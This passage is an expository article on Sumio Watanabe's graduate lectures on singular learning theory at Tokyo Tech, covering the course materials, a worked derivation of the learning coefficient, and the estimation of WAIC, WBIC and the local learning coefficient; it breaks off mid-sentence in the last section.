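# Sumio Watanabe's Tokyo Tech lectures on singular learning theory

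## The course, its materials and what it assumes

Statistical Learning Theory (course code MCS.T403) was a graduate mathematics course that Sumio Watanabe taught in English at Tokyo Institute of Technology (Tokyo Tech). It covered singular learning theory (SLT), his own theory of Bayesian learning, which still holds when a model's best parameters are not a single well-behaved point. The standard results of classical statistics do not apply to such models, of which neural networks are the best known. Tokyo Tech became Institute of Science Tokyo in October 2024 and still publishes the old syllabi. The 2021 and 2022 syllabi, both titled *Statistical Learning Theory*, list the same 14 classes, on Tuesdays and Fridays in the second quarter. Watanabe taught the 2022 classes by livestream.

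Both syllabi use the phrase "easy introduction" seven times, once among the keywords, and always to deny that the course is one. Students needed calculus, complex function theory and probability theory, and the university suggested about 100 minutes of preparation and another 100 of review for every class. Grades were based on written reports, which called for "mathematical proof and heavy calculation". There was no set textbook, only a reference list that included Watanabe's two English books. According to the field on the lecturer's practical experience, Watanabe had concluded after eight years in a company that what people call practical was useless, and that modern mathematics was what helped in building new theory.

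The company was Ricoh, which Watanabe joined in 1987 after degrees in physics and mathematical science. According to his online curriculum vitae, he received a doctorate from Tokyo Tech in 1993 and became a professor there in 2001. He retired at 65, became professor emeritus in April 2024, and is now a visiting senior researcher at RIKEN AIP, a Japanese research centre for artificial intelligence.

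### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each setting w of the parameters. In a neural network, w is the full list of weights. The data X₁, …, Xₙ come from a true distribution q(x), which the statistician does not know. Bayesian learning starts from a prior φ(w), a distribution over the parameters that the statistician chooses before seeing data, and updates it to a posterior:

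posterior(w) = (1/Z) · p(X₁|w) · … · p(Xₙ|w) · φ(w)

Parameters that gave the data a high probability gain weight, and the others lose it. The constant Z makes the total weight equal to one. It is also the probability that the model and prior together give to the data, and the free energy F is −log Z. To predict a new point, the learner averages p(x|w) over the posterior. The generalization loss G is the expected negative log-probability of a new point under this average. Watanabe gives all these definitions on one page of *WAIC and WBIC*, in a slightly more general form that raises the likelihood to a power β. Ordinary Bayesian learning is the case β = 1.

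Watanabe's web page *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty* starts from the premise that all models are wrong and that the real source of the data differs from any particular pair of model and prior. He therefore treats the pair as a candidate to check against data, whereas many textbooks present the prior as a statement of belief. For such checks, it matters a great deal whether one can estimate F and G without knowing q.

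The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w lies from the truth:

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

K(w) is never negative, and it is zero only where p(x|w) and q(x) coincide. Calculating K requires knowing q, but the average negative log-likelihood, L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(Xᵢ|w), is a noisy substitute. Its expected value is K(w) plus a constant that does not depend on w. Since the posterior is proportional to exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w), the posterior's form for large n depends on the shape of K near its minima.

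Classical theory assumes that this shape is a bowl. We can check this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply log p(x|w) responds to small changes in the parameters. Its entry for parameters i and j is the average, over data from the model, of the product of the two derivatives of log p(x|w). If the model matches the truth at a single parameter w₀, this matrix at w₀ is also the matrix of second derivatives of K. If the matrix is also invertible, K rises quadratically in every direction from w₀, the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose width shrinks like 1/√n, and the penalty for having d parameters is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A model is regular if its best parameter is unique and the loss there curves upward in every direction, and singular otherwise.

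The difference appears in a model whose two parameters enter only as a product. Let y = abx + noise, where the noise is standard normal and the input x has mean zero and variance one, and suppose that y does not actually depend on x. Then K(a, b) = ½a²b², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters fill both coordinate axes. The Fisher information matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 everywhere, and at the origin the whole matrix is zero. The posterior does not approach a normal distribution as the amount of data grows, because the data constrain only the product ab and the posterior stays spread along both axes.

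If the true slope were 2 instead of 0, there would still be infinitely many best parameters, but they would lie on the smooth curve ab = 2. Near any point of that curve, one can use ab as a coordinate, which reduces the problem to a regular one with a single parameter. The reduction fails at the origin, which is a singularity in the geometric sense, because both derivatives of ab are zero there and ab cannot serve as a coordinate.

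The crossing also has a statistical effect. A prior that is uniform on the square where a and b each run from −1 to 1 puts about 33 per cent of its mass where K is below 0.005. For a regular bowl, K = ½(a² + b²), the figure is 0.8 per cent. The singular model therefore has far more of its prior close to the truth, which fits the remark on Watanabe's web page *Singular Learning Theory* that singularities make generalization errors very small.

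If any hidden unit in a neural network has an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, an early conference paper by Watanabe, gives layered networks and Gaussian mixtures as models with singular Fisher information matrices. The web page adds Boltzmann machines, reduced rank regression and latent Dirichlet allocation, a model for finding topics in text. In a review for physicists, Watanabe (2024) attributes singularity to hierarchical structure or latent variables (quantities that the model assumes but nobody observes). SLT includes regular models as a special case, so a student can learn it without giving up the classical results.

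### The order of the lectures

An unsigned page for a different course, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, lists the 2021 lectures week by week. That course shares its title with Watanabe's 2009 book, and its teacher planned to read the book with students and "try to follow" Watanabe's series, which the page gives as 14 lectures and an appendix. The page is good evidence for the topics and their order, but no evidence of what Watanabe said in any particular class. Its list matches the official syllabus for the first five classes (an outline, two on probability theory and two on algebraic geometry) and for the last, on applications to statistics. In between, the official schedule has only broad labels, such as "hyperfunction" for classes 6 and 7.

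After the outline and the probability theory, lectures 4 and 5 covered algebraic geometry and the resolution of singularities. The central result is a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Applied to K, it means that a suitable change of coordinates makes the function look, near each point, like a product of powers of the coordinates. The example ½a²b² already has that form, which makes it easy to work with. For most models, K does not, and its singularities have to be resolved before anyone can integrate over them.

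Lecture 6 introduced the zeta function, an integral of K(w) raised to a complex power z and weighted by the prior. The position of its largest pole gives the learning coefficient λ, which replaces d/2 in the formulas and is called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) in geometry. Lectures 7 to 9 connected this pole to statements about data, using Schwartz distributions (generalized functions such as the delta function), the state density function (which measures how much prior weight lies where K equals a given small value), and the asymptotic expansion of the resulting integrals for large n.

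The earlier lectures dealt with K, which the learner cannot observe. Lecture 10, on empirical processes, introduced the randomness of the sample. The gap between L_n and its average is a random function on the whole parameter space, so the course needed a central limit theorem for functions rather than the ordinary one for single numbers. In singular models, the random part, scaled in the natural way, also tends to 0/0 as K approaches zero and has no definite limit. The coordinates from the resolution theorem, already used for K, solve this problem as well.

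Lectures 11 and 12 covered the free energy and the generalization loss. Lecture 13 covered cross-validation, information criteria (formulas that estimate the free energy or the generalization loss from the data) and phase transitions, in which the posterior moves abruptly from one region of parameter space to another. Lecture 14 was on applications, and the appendix was on particular learning models. On his web page about the theory, Watanabe describes nearly the same route, from the resolution theorem through zeta functions, Schwartz distributions and state densities to free energy and generalization loss, and calls it "an extremely difficult journey".

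### What became of the course

Institute of Science Tokyo's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2023) still lists Watanabe as instructor, but all 14 classes are marked "under planning". The keywords, which include VC dimension, support vector machines and boosting, belong to a different body of theory from SLT, and the textbook is by Takafumi Kanamori. The entry therefore does not show what Watanabe taught in his last year. Kanamori is the instructor in Institute of Science Tokyo's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2024), which covers kernel methods, the universal approximation theorem for neural networks, and Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Institute of Science Tokyo's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2026) has much the same content and the same instructor. Neither of these two schedules for the course, MCS.T403, includes SLT.

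The 2021 lectures had a page on Watanabe's old Tokyo Tech homepage. The Internet Archive still has the two-page note on WAIC and WBIC from that site, but it gives only definitions and theorems, without proofs, and is no substitute for the slides. On his current homepage, Watanabe lists recent articles and refers people who want lectures to a YouTube search for the theory's name. It is safer to plan on learning from the books than to count on finding the lecture slides.

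Watanabe's other teaching does not fill the gap. *Data Analysis* (Institute of Science Tokyo, 2023) was an undergraduate course in Japanese that built on probability and mathematical statistics. Watanabe also gave an intensive course at Osaka University in 2019. Joe Suzuki, a professor at Osaka, looked back at its materials in *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan* (Suzuki, 2023) and found them closer to general Bayesian theory than to the core of Watanabe's work. Suzuki attributes this to consideration for the audience, and adds that he would have taught the core whether or not the students ran away. The seven warnings in the MCS.T403 syllabus suggest that Watanabe, too, was willing to lose students in order to teach the core in Tokyo.

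### Ways to study the theory now

The lecture list is still useful as a reading plan for *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), known in the field as the grey book. Chapter 1 includes the probability theory. Lectures 4 and 5 correspond to chapters 2 and 3, lectures 6 to 9 to chapter 4, and lecture 10 to chapter 5. Chapter 6 contains the main theorems on free energy and generalization, chapter 7 covers the particular learning machines from the appendix, and chapter 8 covers the information criteria.

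Watanabe says in the preface to the grey book that readers need no specialized mathematical knowledge, because each chapter introduces what it uses. This is formally true, but chapters 2 to 5 cover singularity theory, algebraic geometry, distributions and empirical processes in only about 110 pages. *Learn about SLT*, a reading list from the alignment non-profit Timaeus, describes these background chapters as rather quick and the whole book as a research monograph that is not easy to read. The subject was hard even for Suzuki, who had published on algebraic curves and knew Bayesian statistics well but could not follow Watanabe's talk on it at a workshop around 1999. The book suits readers who want the complete proofs and have months to study them.

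*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018), the green book, is the better choice for a statistician. It stays closer to Bayesian learning, has many exercises at the end of each chapter, and proves most of its results, though it takes some technical facts from the grey book without proof. It also covers the case in which no parameter reproduces the true distribution. Watanabe needed an extra condition for this case, "relatively finite variance", which limits how much the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and another can fluctuate compared with its average. Since real models are rarely exactly right, this part is worth reading for anyone who wants to apply the theory.

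Watanabe's 2022 survey, *Recent advances in algebraic geometry and Bayesian statistics*, is much shorter than either book. Timaeus lists it among its advanced materials, and it best suits readers who already know some of the mathematics and want the main results in one place before deciding which proofs to study.

Suzuki wrote *WAIC and WBIC with R Stan* for people who had tried to learn Watanabe's theory and failed. It has 100 exercises, runnable code in R and Stan (a program for sampling from posteriors), and a full chapter on regular models before the singular ones. Suzuki assumes roughly first-year university statistics, though a later chapter on the essence of WAIC covers state densities. He argues that the theory draws on several difficult fields but uses only a small part of each, so a guide can pick out those parts. He also worries that most users just follow the rule "use WAIC or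 WBIC when the model is not regular", and points out that the theory does not cover every non-regular model. The book is probably the easiest introduction for self-study with a computer.

The nearest thing to a successor of the Tokyo lectures is the course Daniel Windisch gave at KU Leuven in Belgium between February and May 2026. Windisch (2026) offered online attendance and downloadable lecture notes. The emphasis differs from Watanabe's. The third session covers schemes, analytic spaces and coherent sheaves, three sessions cover the free energy formula and its proof, and the last three cover methods for calculating real log canonical thresholds, including reductions for people who do not know analytic geometry. No session is devoted to hyperfunctions or empirical processes. One of the opening questions is why an algebraic geometer should care, and algebraic geometers will get the most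 from the course.

Opinions differ on whether newcomers should read Watanabe. *Singular Learning Theory*, a collection page on LessWrong, a forum where much discussion of AI alignment takes place, relays the judgement that his two books are the canonical references. DanielFilan's entry of the same name on a sister site lists the same two. A more sceptical view is that most people interested in SLT should know the outline of the originals but spend little time in them, since newer posts explain most of what they want to know. On this view, those who insist on reading the books should work through them chapter by chapter with an AI model's help. The reply is that the posts are well known, that nobody has named a better textbook-level treatment, and that the grey book explains its material about as well as other books of its kind.

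The two positions suit different readers. Someone who wants to know what λ means and why people measure it in neural networks can start with Liam Carroll's sequence, which opens with *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* and grew out of a master's thesis. They will learn this much faster there than from chapter 6 of the grey book. The posts are a weaker guide for someone who has to judge whether a theorem applies to a given model, because the conditions are in the proofs, and for those the reader still has to go to the books. One of the more detailed newer series, *Singular Learning Theory Comprehensive 1*, is a direct adaptation of Watanabe's texts and of a Python version of Suzuki's book, written by someone who was still learning the subject and asked readers for feedback.

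## Deriving the learning coefficient, step by step

The derivation starts from the definition of the free energy F and ends with formulas for F and the generalization loss G that both contain λ. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) follows the same order of steps as the lectures.

Two small models show every step. In both, the input x is standard normal, the noise has variance one, and the true output is pure noise. The first is the earlier product model, y = abx + noise, with K = ½a²b². The second is y = (a² + b²)x + noise, with K = ½(a² + b²)². The second model has a unique best parameter, because K is zero only at the origin, but it is still singular because all second derivatives of K vanish there. The prior only has to be positive near the origin. The numerical values below use a uniform prior on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1.

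### Why the quadratic approximation fails

Let w₀ be a best parameter and let K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w₀). Then the definition of F becomes

F = n L_n(w₀) − log ∫ exp(−n K_n(w)) φ(w) dw

The first term measures how well the best parameter fits the data. The second is the price of not knowing that parameter in advance. K_n fluctuates around its expected value K, and it helps to ignore the fluctuation at first and study

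I(n) = ∫ exp(−n K(w)) φ(w) dw

When n is large, only parameters with K(w) of order 1/n or less contribute much. The classical Laplace approximation replaces K near w₀ with a quadratic function that has the same matrix H of second derivatives. The integral is then Gaussian, and I(n) ≈ φ(w₀) (2π/n)^(d/2) / √det H. Its negative logarithm is (d/2) log n, the penalty in the BIC, plus a constant.

In both examples H is the zero matrix at the origin, so this formula divides by zero. Adding more terms to the approximation around one point would not fix this for the product model, because its best parameters fill two lines. But we can calculate that model's integral directly. For a fixed a, the integrand is a bell curve in b with a width of about 1/(|a|√n), as long as |a| is well above 1/√n. Integrating these widths over |a| from 1/√n to 1 gives a result proportional to (log n)/√n. A regular model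 with two parameters would give 1/n, which is much smaller. Most models do not allow this shortcut, but the algebraic geometry in the course provides a method that works for all of them.

### Changing the coordinates

Hironaka's theorem applies when K is analytic, meaning that a convergent power series represents it near every point. On a compact parameter region, there is then a change of coordinates w = g(u), made up of finitely many local patches, such that in each patch

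K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) · … · u_d^(h_d)|

The exponents k_j and h_j are non-negative integers, and b(u) is a positive function. The integral now runs over u instead of w, so it must include the Jacobian |g′(u)|, the factor by which g stretches volume. The map g is one-to-one away from the zeros of K, so it changes the geometry only where K vanishes.

The product model has this form from the start, apart from the harmless factor ½. Both k's are 1 and both h's are 0. The second model does not, because (a² + b²)² is not a product of powers of a and b. The remedy is a blow-up, the basic move in Hironaka's proof:

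a = u, b = uv

Here v is the slope of the line from the origin to (a, b), and u is the position along that line. The origin becomes the line u = 0, with one point for each slope. In the new coordinates K = ½u⁴(1 + v²)², and the Jacobian is |u|. The factor ½(1 + v²)² is never zero, so rescaling u absorbs it. This leaves 2k = 4 and h = 1 for u, and no power of v. A second patch, a = uv and b = u, covers the steep lines and gives the same exponents by symmetry.

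One blow-up suffices here. Harder functions need several in succession, but Hironaka proved that the process always ends.

### The zeta function

Different people may resolve the same K in different ways, and it is not obvious that they will end up with the same numbers. The zeta function settles this, because its definition does not mention the new coordinates:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw

The integral converges when the real part of z is positive, and analytic continuation extends it to the rest of the complex plane, apart from poles on the negative real axis. In the resolved coordinates it splits, to leading order, into one-dimensional integrals such as

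∫₀¹ u^(2kz + h) du = 1/(2kz + h + 1)

Each of these has a pole at z = −(h + 1)/(2k). The largest pole of ζ is therefore at −λ, where λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all patches and all coordinates with k_j ≠ 0. The multiplicity m is the order of this pole, which is the largest number of coordinates in a single patch that reach this minimum.

For the product model, each coordinate gives (0 + 1)/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With the uniform prior, the zeta function is 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at z = −1/2. For the second model, u gives (1 + 1)/4 and v does not count, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

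For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, provided that the best parameter has positive prior density and lies in the interior of the parameter region. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states these conditions explicitly. For a singular model with a positive prior, λ is at most d/2. The prior matters because its zeros add to the exponents h_j. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, is zero at singularities. According to Watanabe, this makes λ at least d/2, which removes the advantage of a singular model.

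### How much of the prior lies near the truth

Grouping the parameters by their value of K turns the zeta function into an integral over the state density v(t), the prior mass at K = t:

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z v(t) dt

This is the Mellin transform of v, and inverting it recovers v from ζ. A pole of order m at −λ corresponds to a term proportional to t^(λ−1) (−log t)^(m−1) for small t. Integrating that term gives the prior mass of the region where K is below t:

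V(t) ≈ c t^λ (−log t)^(m−1)

λ describes how fast the volume of the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance t decreases. In a regular model, that set is roughly an ellipsoid with radius proportional to √t, so its volume shrinks like t^(d/2). The same function v gives the rate for I(n), since I(n) = ∫ exp(−nt) v(t) dt. Substituting t = s/n takes out a factor of n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), whose negative logarithm is λ log n − (m−1) log log n.

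The table compares the two examples with a regular model, y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal. The last two columns are for n = 1000.

| Model | λ | m | Prior mass with K < 0.005 | Prior mass with K < 0.00005 | λ log n − (m−1) log log n | −log I(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = abx + noise | 1/2 | 2 | 33% | 5.6% | 1.52 | 1.82 |
| y = (a² + b²)x + noise | 1/2 | 1 | 7.9% | 0.79% | 3.45 | 3.47 |
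| y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 6.91 | 6.46 |

The BIC penalty is 6.91 for all three models, because the number of parameters is the only property of the model it uses. Tightening the threshold by a factor of 100 divides the prior mass by 100 in the regular model, by 10 in the second example, and by only about 6 in the product model, where the logarithm slows the decline.

### Bringing back the randomness of the data

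The real exponent contains K_n, which is the sample average of f(x, w) = log [p(x|w₀) / p(x|w)]. To compare it with K, one writes

K_n(w) = K(w) − √(K(w)/n) · ξ_n(w)

where ξ_n is the sampling fluctuation on a scale that should stay stable as n grows. At the best parameters, however, this definition of ξ_n reads 0/0. In the product model f = ½a²b²x² − abxy and √K = |ab|/√2. As ab shrinks to zero, f/√K tends to −√2·xy from the positive side and to +√2·xy from the negative side. The fluctuation therefore jumps at the two axes, which is exactly where the posterior concentrates.

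The resolved coordinates remove the jump. Write u^k for the product of the u_j^(k_j), which is a square root of K that keeps its sign. If the variance of f is small enough wherever K is small (the precise condition comes below), then f is divisible by u^k, so that f = r(x, u) u^k for some function r that is analytic in u. The fluctuation becomes

ξ_n(u) = (1/√n) Σ [u^k − r(Xᵢ, u)]

This is a sum of independent random functions with mean zero, even where K = 0. A central limit theorem from empirical process theory implies that ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

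The exponent −nK_n is now −n u^(2k) + √n u^k ξ_n(u). On a patch where u^k is positive, setting t = n u^(2k) turns it into −t + √t ξ_n(u). The remaining dependence on sample size is the factor n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1) from the state density. Noise in the data changes the constant in front of this factor but not the rate, so λ and m are the same as in the calculation without noise.

In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines* (1999), Watanabe derived the rate for the expected free energy by a shorter route. Jensen's inequality gives −log I(n) as an upper bound on the expected second term of F. For a lower bound, Watanabe showed that the largest value of |ξ_n| over all parameters has a finite mean square, whatever n is. So, at most, the noise replaces n by n/2 in the integral and shifts F by a bounded amount on average. Both bounds grow like λ log n − (m−1) log log n, so the expected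 second term does too.

### The two formulas and their conditions

The full result for the free energy is

F = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R_n

where R_n is a random term that stays bounded in probability. It converges in distribution, and its limit depends on the model, the prior and the Gaussian process. For the generalization loss, with L(w₀) as the expected negative log-likelihood at the best parameter,

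E[G] = L(w₀) + λ/n + terms smaller than 1/n

The first formula suggests the second, because the expected generalization loss at sample size n is exactly the expected increase in F when one more data point arrives, and λ log(n+1) − λ log n is about λ/n. This isn't a proof, because a bounded remainder could still change by more than 1/n from one sample size to the next. The 1999 paper therefore gave the formula only on the assumption that the error has an asymptotic expansion. *Singularities in Learning Theory* (Watanabe, 2006) states the result without that assumption, but adds a condition on how often the log-likelihood ratio can take extreme values. It refers to a Japanese book by Watanabe from the same year for the proofs, which have been available in English since the grey book of 2009.

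At n = 1000 the expected excess loss is about 0.0005 for both examples and 0.001 for the regular model. The two examples differ in free energy but not in the leading term of the generalization loss, because m affects that loss only through a smaller correction. According to the 1999 paper, that correction would be −(m−1)/(n log n), which is about −0.00014 for the product model.

R_n is not negligible at this sample size. Even without noise, −log I(n) for the product model is 1.82 rather than 1.52. With noise, R_n depends on ξ = (1/√n) Σ xᵢyᵢ, which is close to standard normal. When ξ = 2, F is about 1.7 lower than when ξ = 0, a change larger than the whole penalty of 1.52. About one data set in 20 has |ξ| ≥ 2. The logarithmic terms eventually dominate, but log n grows so slowly that this can require a very large n.

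The theorems need independent data from one distribution, a compact parameter region, a sufficiently smooth prior, and a log-likelihood that is analytic in the parameters. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, violate the last condition. Simon Pepin Lehalleur writes in his 2024 lecture slides, *Singular Learning Theory*, that the practical response is to pretend everything is close enough to analytic, which seems to work well empirically.

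When no parameter reproduces the true distribution, K stands for L(w) − L(w₀), so that its minimum is still zero, and the condition of relatively finite variance comes in. For some constant c₀,

E[f(X, w)²] ≤ c₀ K(w) for every w

The condition holds automatically if the model is regular or contains the true distribution, but otherwise it has to be checked. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) points out that when it holds, f must be zero wherever K = 0, so all the best parameters give the same distribution.

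A coin example shows what goes wrong without the condition. Suppose the coin is fair, but the model's closest heads probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6. Both are equally far from the truth, so K is zero at both. After 1000 tosses, their log-likelihoods differ by log 1.5 times the number of heads minus the number of tails, and this difference has a standard deviation of about 13. Such differences grow like √n, much faster than a penalty of order log n. Nagayasu and Watanabe, in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (2020), derived the free energy and generalization loss when several distributions are equally good and found terms that the standard formulas lack.

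### What the theorem leaves out

Both formulas describe averages over the Bayesian posterior, and the advantage of singular models depends on that averaging. If one uses the maximum likelihood parameter instead, the excess loss typically depends on the largest squared fluctuation over the whole set of best parameters. A larger set gives more room to fit noise, and Watanabe's survey cites this as a reason to prefer Bayesian inference in singular models. The theorem does not address whether λ is informative about a network trained by gradient descent.

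The formulas also describe the limit of large n. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) warns that even a huge sample is far from infinite for a deep network. At realistic sample sizes, the posterior may concentrate in a region with slightly higher loss and smaller λ, then jump to another region as data accumulate. The formulas also assume independent data, although *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, where the data are not identically distributed.

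The largest practical gap is computing λ, which depends on the unknown true distribution as well as on the model. Hironaka's procedure is finite but generally takes too much computation to carry out. The problem is simpler when K splits into two functions of separate parameters. If K is their sum, and the prior factorizes in the same way, their learning coefficients add. If K is their product, its learning coefficient is the smaller of the two. Otherwise, researchers have mostly derived λ for one model family at a time. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) lists mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines, Bayesian networks, deep linear networks and factor analysis among the cases with exact results.

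Their own contribution is the first algorithm that finds λ at a given point for any polynomial K in two parameters. It plots the exponents of each term as a point in the plane, finds where the diagonal meets the boundary of the region above and to the right of these points, and takes the reciprocal of the coordinate there. For both a²b² and (a² + b²)², the meeting point is (2, 2), so λ is 1/2. The same calculation gives 1 for (a − b)², whose zeros form a line, but the correct value is 1/2, so the algorithm first changes the coordinates where necessary. They applied it to small polynomial networks that reuse the same weights in every layer and found that λ can fall as layers are added.

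For networks with one hidden layer, the 1999 paper contains an exact value. The model is y = a tanh(bx) + c tanh(dx) + noise, and the true output is again pure noise. Watanabe's resolution gives λ = 2/3 and m = 1, so λ is a third of the value 2 that half the parameter count would suggest. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives a general upper bound. For this model, the calculation starts with 2, the number of input weights, and subtracts the orders of the non-zero derivatives of tanh at zero (1, 3, 5 and so on) in turn. Each order subtracted in full counts as 1, and one subtracted in part counts as a fraction. At most two orders can be used, because there are two output weights. Subtracting the first order leaves 1, which is a third of the second order, so the bound on 2λ is 4/3, which matches the exact value of λ. Kurumadani's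 bound agrees with the known values when the network has one input. With two or more inputs it can be too high, and for most such networks no exact formula is known.

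## Estimating WAIC, WBIC and the local learning coefficient from samples

λ is known for only a few models, so people usually estimate the theory's quantities from samples. A sampler draws parameter settings from the posterior, or from a modified version of it, and each estimate is an average over these draws. WAIC estimates the generalization loss G, WBIC estimates the free energy F, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is a version of λ for one trained set of weights. None of these estimates requires knowing the true distribution. The definitions of WAIC and WBIC below come from Watanabe's archived note.

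### WAIC and the generalization loss

With E_w as the average over the posterior, the training loss of the Bayesian prediction is

T = −(1/n) Σ log E_w[p(Xᵢ|w)]

T is too optimistic as an estimate of G, because the same data produced the posterior. The correction uses the functional variance V, which is the posterior variance of log p(Xᵢ|w), summed over the data points:

WAIC = T + V/n

To calculate it, one records the likelihood of every data point under every draw. Here is a toy case with two data points and two equally weighted draws:

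| Data point | Likelihood, draw 1 | Likelihood, draw 2 | Mean | −log of the mean | Variance of the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.120 |
| X₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.302 |

T is the average of the fifth column, about 1.407. V is the sum of the last column, so V/n is 0.211 and WAIC is 1.618. Averaging the log-likelihoods is an easy mistake and would give 1.508 for T. Some software reports WAIC multiplied by 2n, which would be 6.47 here, so published values are comparable only if they use the same scale.

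Watanabe proved that the expected values of WAIC and G differ only by a term of order 1/n², even if the model is singular or does not contain the true distribution. WAIC is therefore accurate enough, averaged over data sets, to reflect the λ/n term in G. On a single data set, however, WAIC also has a random error of order 1/n, so a difference of that size between two models may be due to chance.

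Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) describe WAIC and older criteria as within-sample error plus a correction for bias. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) takes the loss at the maximum likelihood parameter and adds d/n. In a regular model that contains the truth, V is close to d for large n, so WAIC and AIC agree up to terms smaller than 1/n. In a singular model, d/n is the wrong correction. The deviance information criterion (DIC) has a different weakness, because it evaluates the loss at the posterior mean of the parameters. Suppose the true slope in y = abx + noise is 2 and the prior is wide and symmetric. Half of the posterior then lies where a and b are both positive and half where both are negative, so the mean is near (0, 0), which predicts a slope near zero.

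Leave-one-out cross-validation scores each point with a posterior fitted to all the other points. It can be computed without refitting the model n times, because the predictive density of Xᵢ given the other points equals 1/E_w[1/p(Xᵢ|w)], where the average is over the ordinary posterior. In the toy case the score is 1.609, close to the WAIC of 1.618. According to Watanabe's note, the two scores differ by a term of order 1/n². When both are expanded in the cumulants of log p(Xᵢ|w), their mean, variance and skewness terms agree, and they differ only from the fourth cumulant on. The scores can therefore differ substantially when the log-likelihood of a single point varies greatly between draws, so it is a warning sign if a few points contribute most of V.

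Many practitioners prefer cross-validation for this reason. Vehtari and Gelman (2017) use Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), which replaces the most extreme values of 1/p(Xᵢ|w) with values from a fitted distribution. They found it more robust than WAIC with weak priors or influential observations. *Widely applicable information criterion (WAIC)*, the R Documentation manual page for the package loo, also recommends PSIS because it provides useful diagnostics. WAIC is still easy to compute and useful for checking the theory, but PSIS is the safer choice for routine model comparison.

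### WBIC and the free energy

F is harder to estimate than G, because it is an integral over the whole prior and the posterior covers only a small part of that. One way around this is to flatten the posterior, by raising the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1. Physicists call β the inverse temperature. Let

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ L_n(w)) φ(w) dw

F(0) is zero because the prior integrates to one, and the derivative of F(β) is the mean of nL_n(w) under the flattened posterior. The free energy F = F(1) is therefore the integral of this mean from β = 0 to β = 1. Thermodynamic integration, the standard method, estimates the mean at many temperatures and adds up the results.

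WBIC needs only one temperature. By the mean value theorem, some β between 0 and 1 gives a mean exactly equal to F. To leading order the mean at β is nL_n(w₀) + λ/β, whereas F is nL_n(w₀) + λ log n. These are equal if β = 1/log n, whatever λ is. So one can choose the temperature without knowing λ:

WBIC = mean of nL_n(w) over the posterior with β = 1/log n

With n = 1000, β is about 0.145, which gives the data the weight of about 145 observations. WBIC therefore needs a separate run of the sampler, because the draws used for WAIC come from the ordinary posterior, which has a different temperature. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2013) proves that WBIC has the same leading terms as F, even for singular models and models that do not contain the true distribution.

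We can calculate what a perfect sampler would return for the three small models in the derivation. The table uses n = 1000, the uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]², and K instead of its noisy version. Each penalty is the amount by which F, WBIC or BIC exceeds nL_n(w₀).

| Model | Exact penalty in F | WBIC penalty | BIC penalty | True λ | λ implied by WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = abx + noise | 1.82 | 2.35 | 6.91 | 1/2 | 0.34 |
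| y = (a² + b²)x + noise | 3.47 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise | 6.46 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 1 | 1.00 |

WBIC and BIC agree in the regular model, but WBIC is much closer to F than BIC is in both singular models. The product model is the least accurate case because its multiplicity is 2. Dividing its WBIC penalty by log n gives 0.34 instead of 0.5, and even with a million data points the result would be only 0.42.

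Real data add a random error, which Watanabe's note gives as order (log n)^(1/2). At n = 1000 this is about 2.6, compared with 6.9 for log n, so small differences in WBIC between models are not decisive. WBIC also misses the effect of a very weak prior. Widening the square in the regular model from ±1 to ±1000 raises the exact penalty to 20.3, because the prior now puts far less mass near the truth, but the WBIC penalty stays at 6.91. Estimating the marginal likelihood itself under such a prior therefore requires another method.

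### Localizing the estimate

In a large neural network, no sampler can be expected to explore the whole posterior. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, whose first version had the title *Quantifying degeneracy in singular models via the learning coefficient*, therefore study only the surroundings of one trained set of weights w*. They define the LLC by how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks in a small ball around w*. It is hard to confine a sampler to a ball, so they replace the ball with a Gaussian pull towards w*. The draws come from a density proportional to

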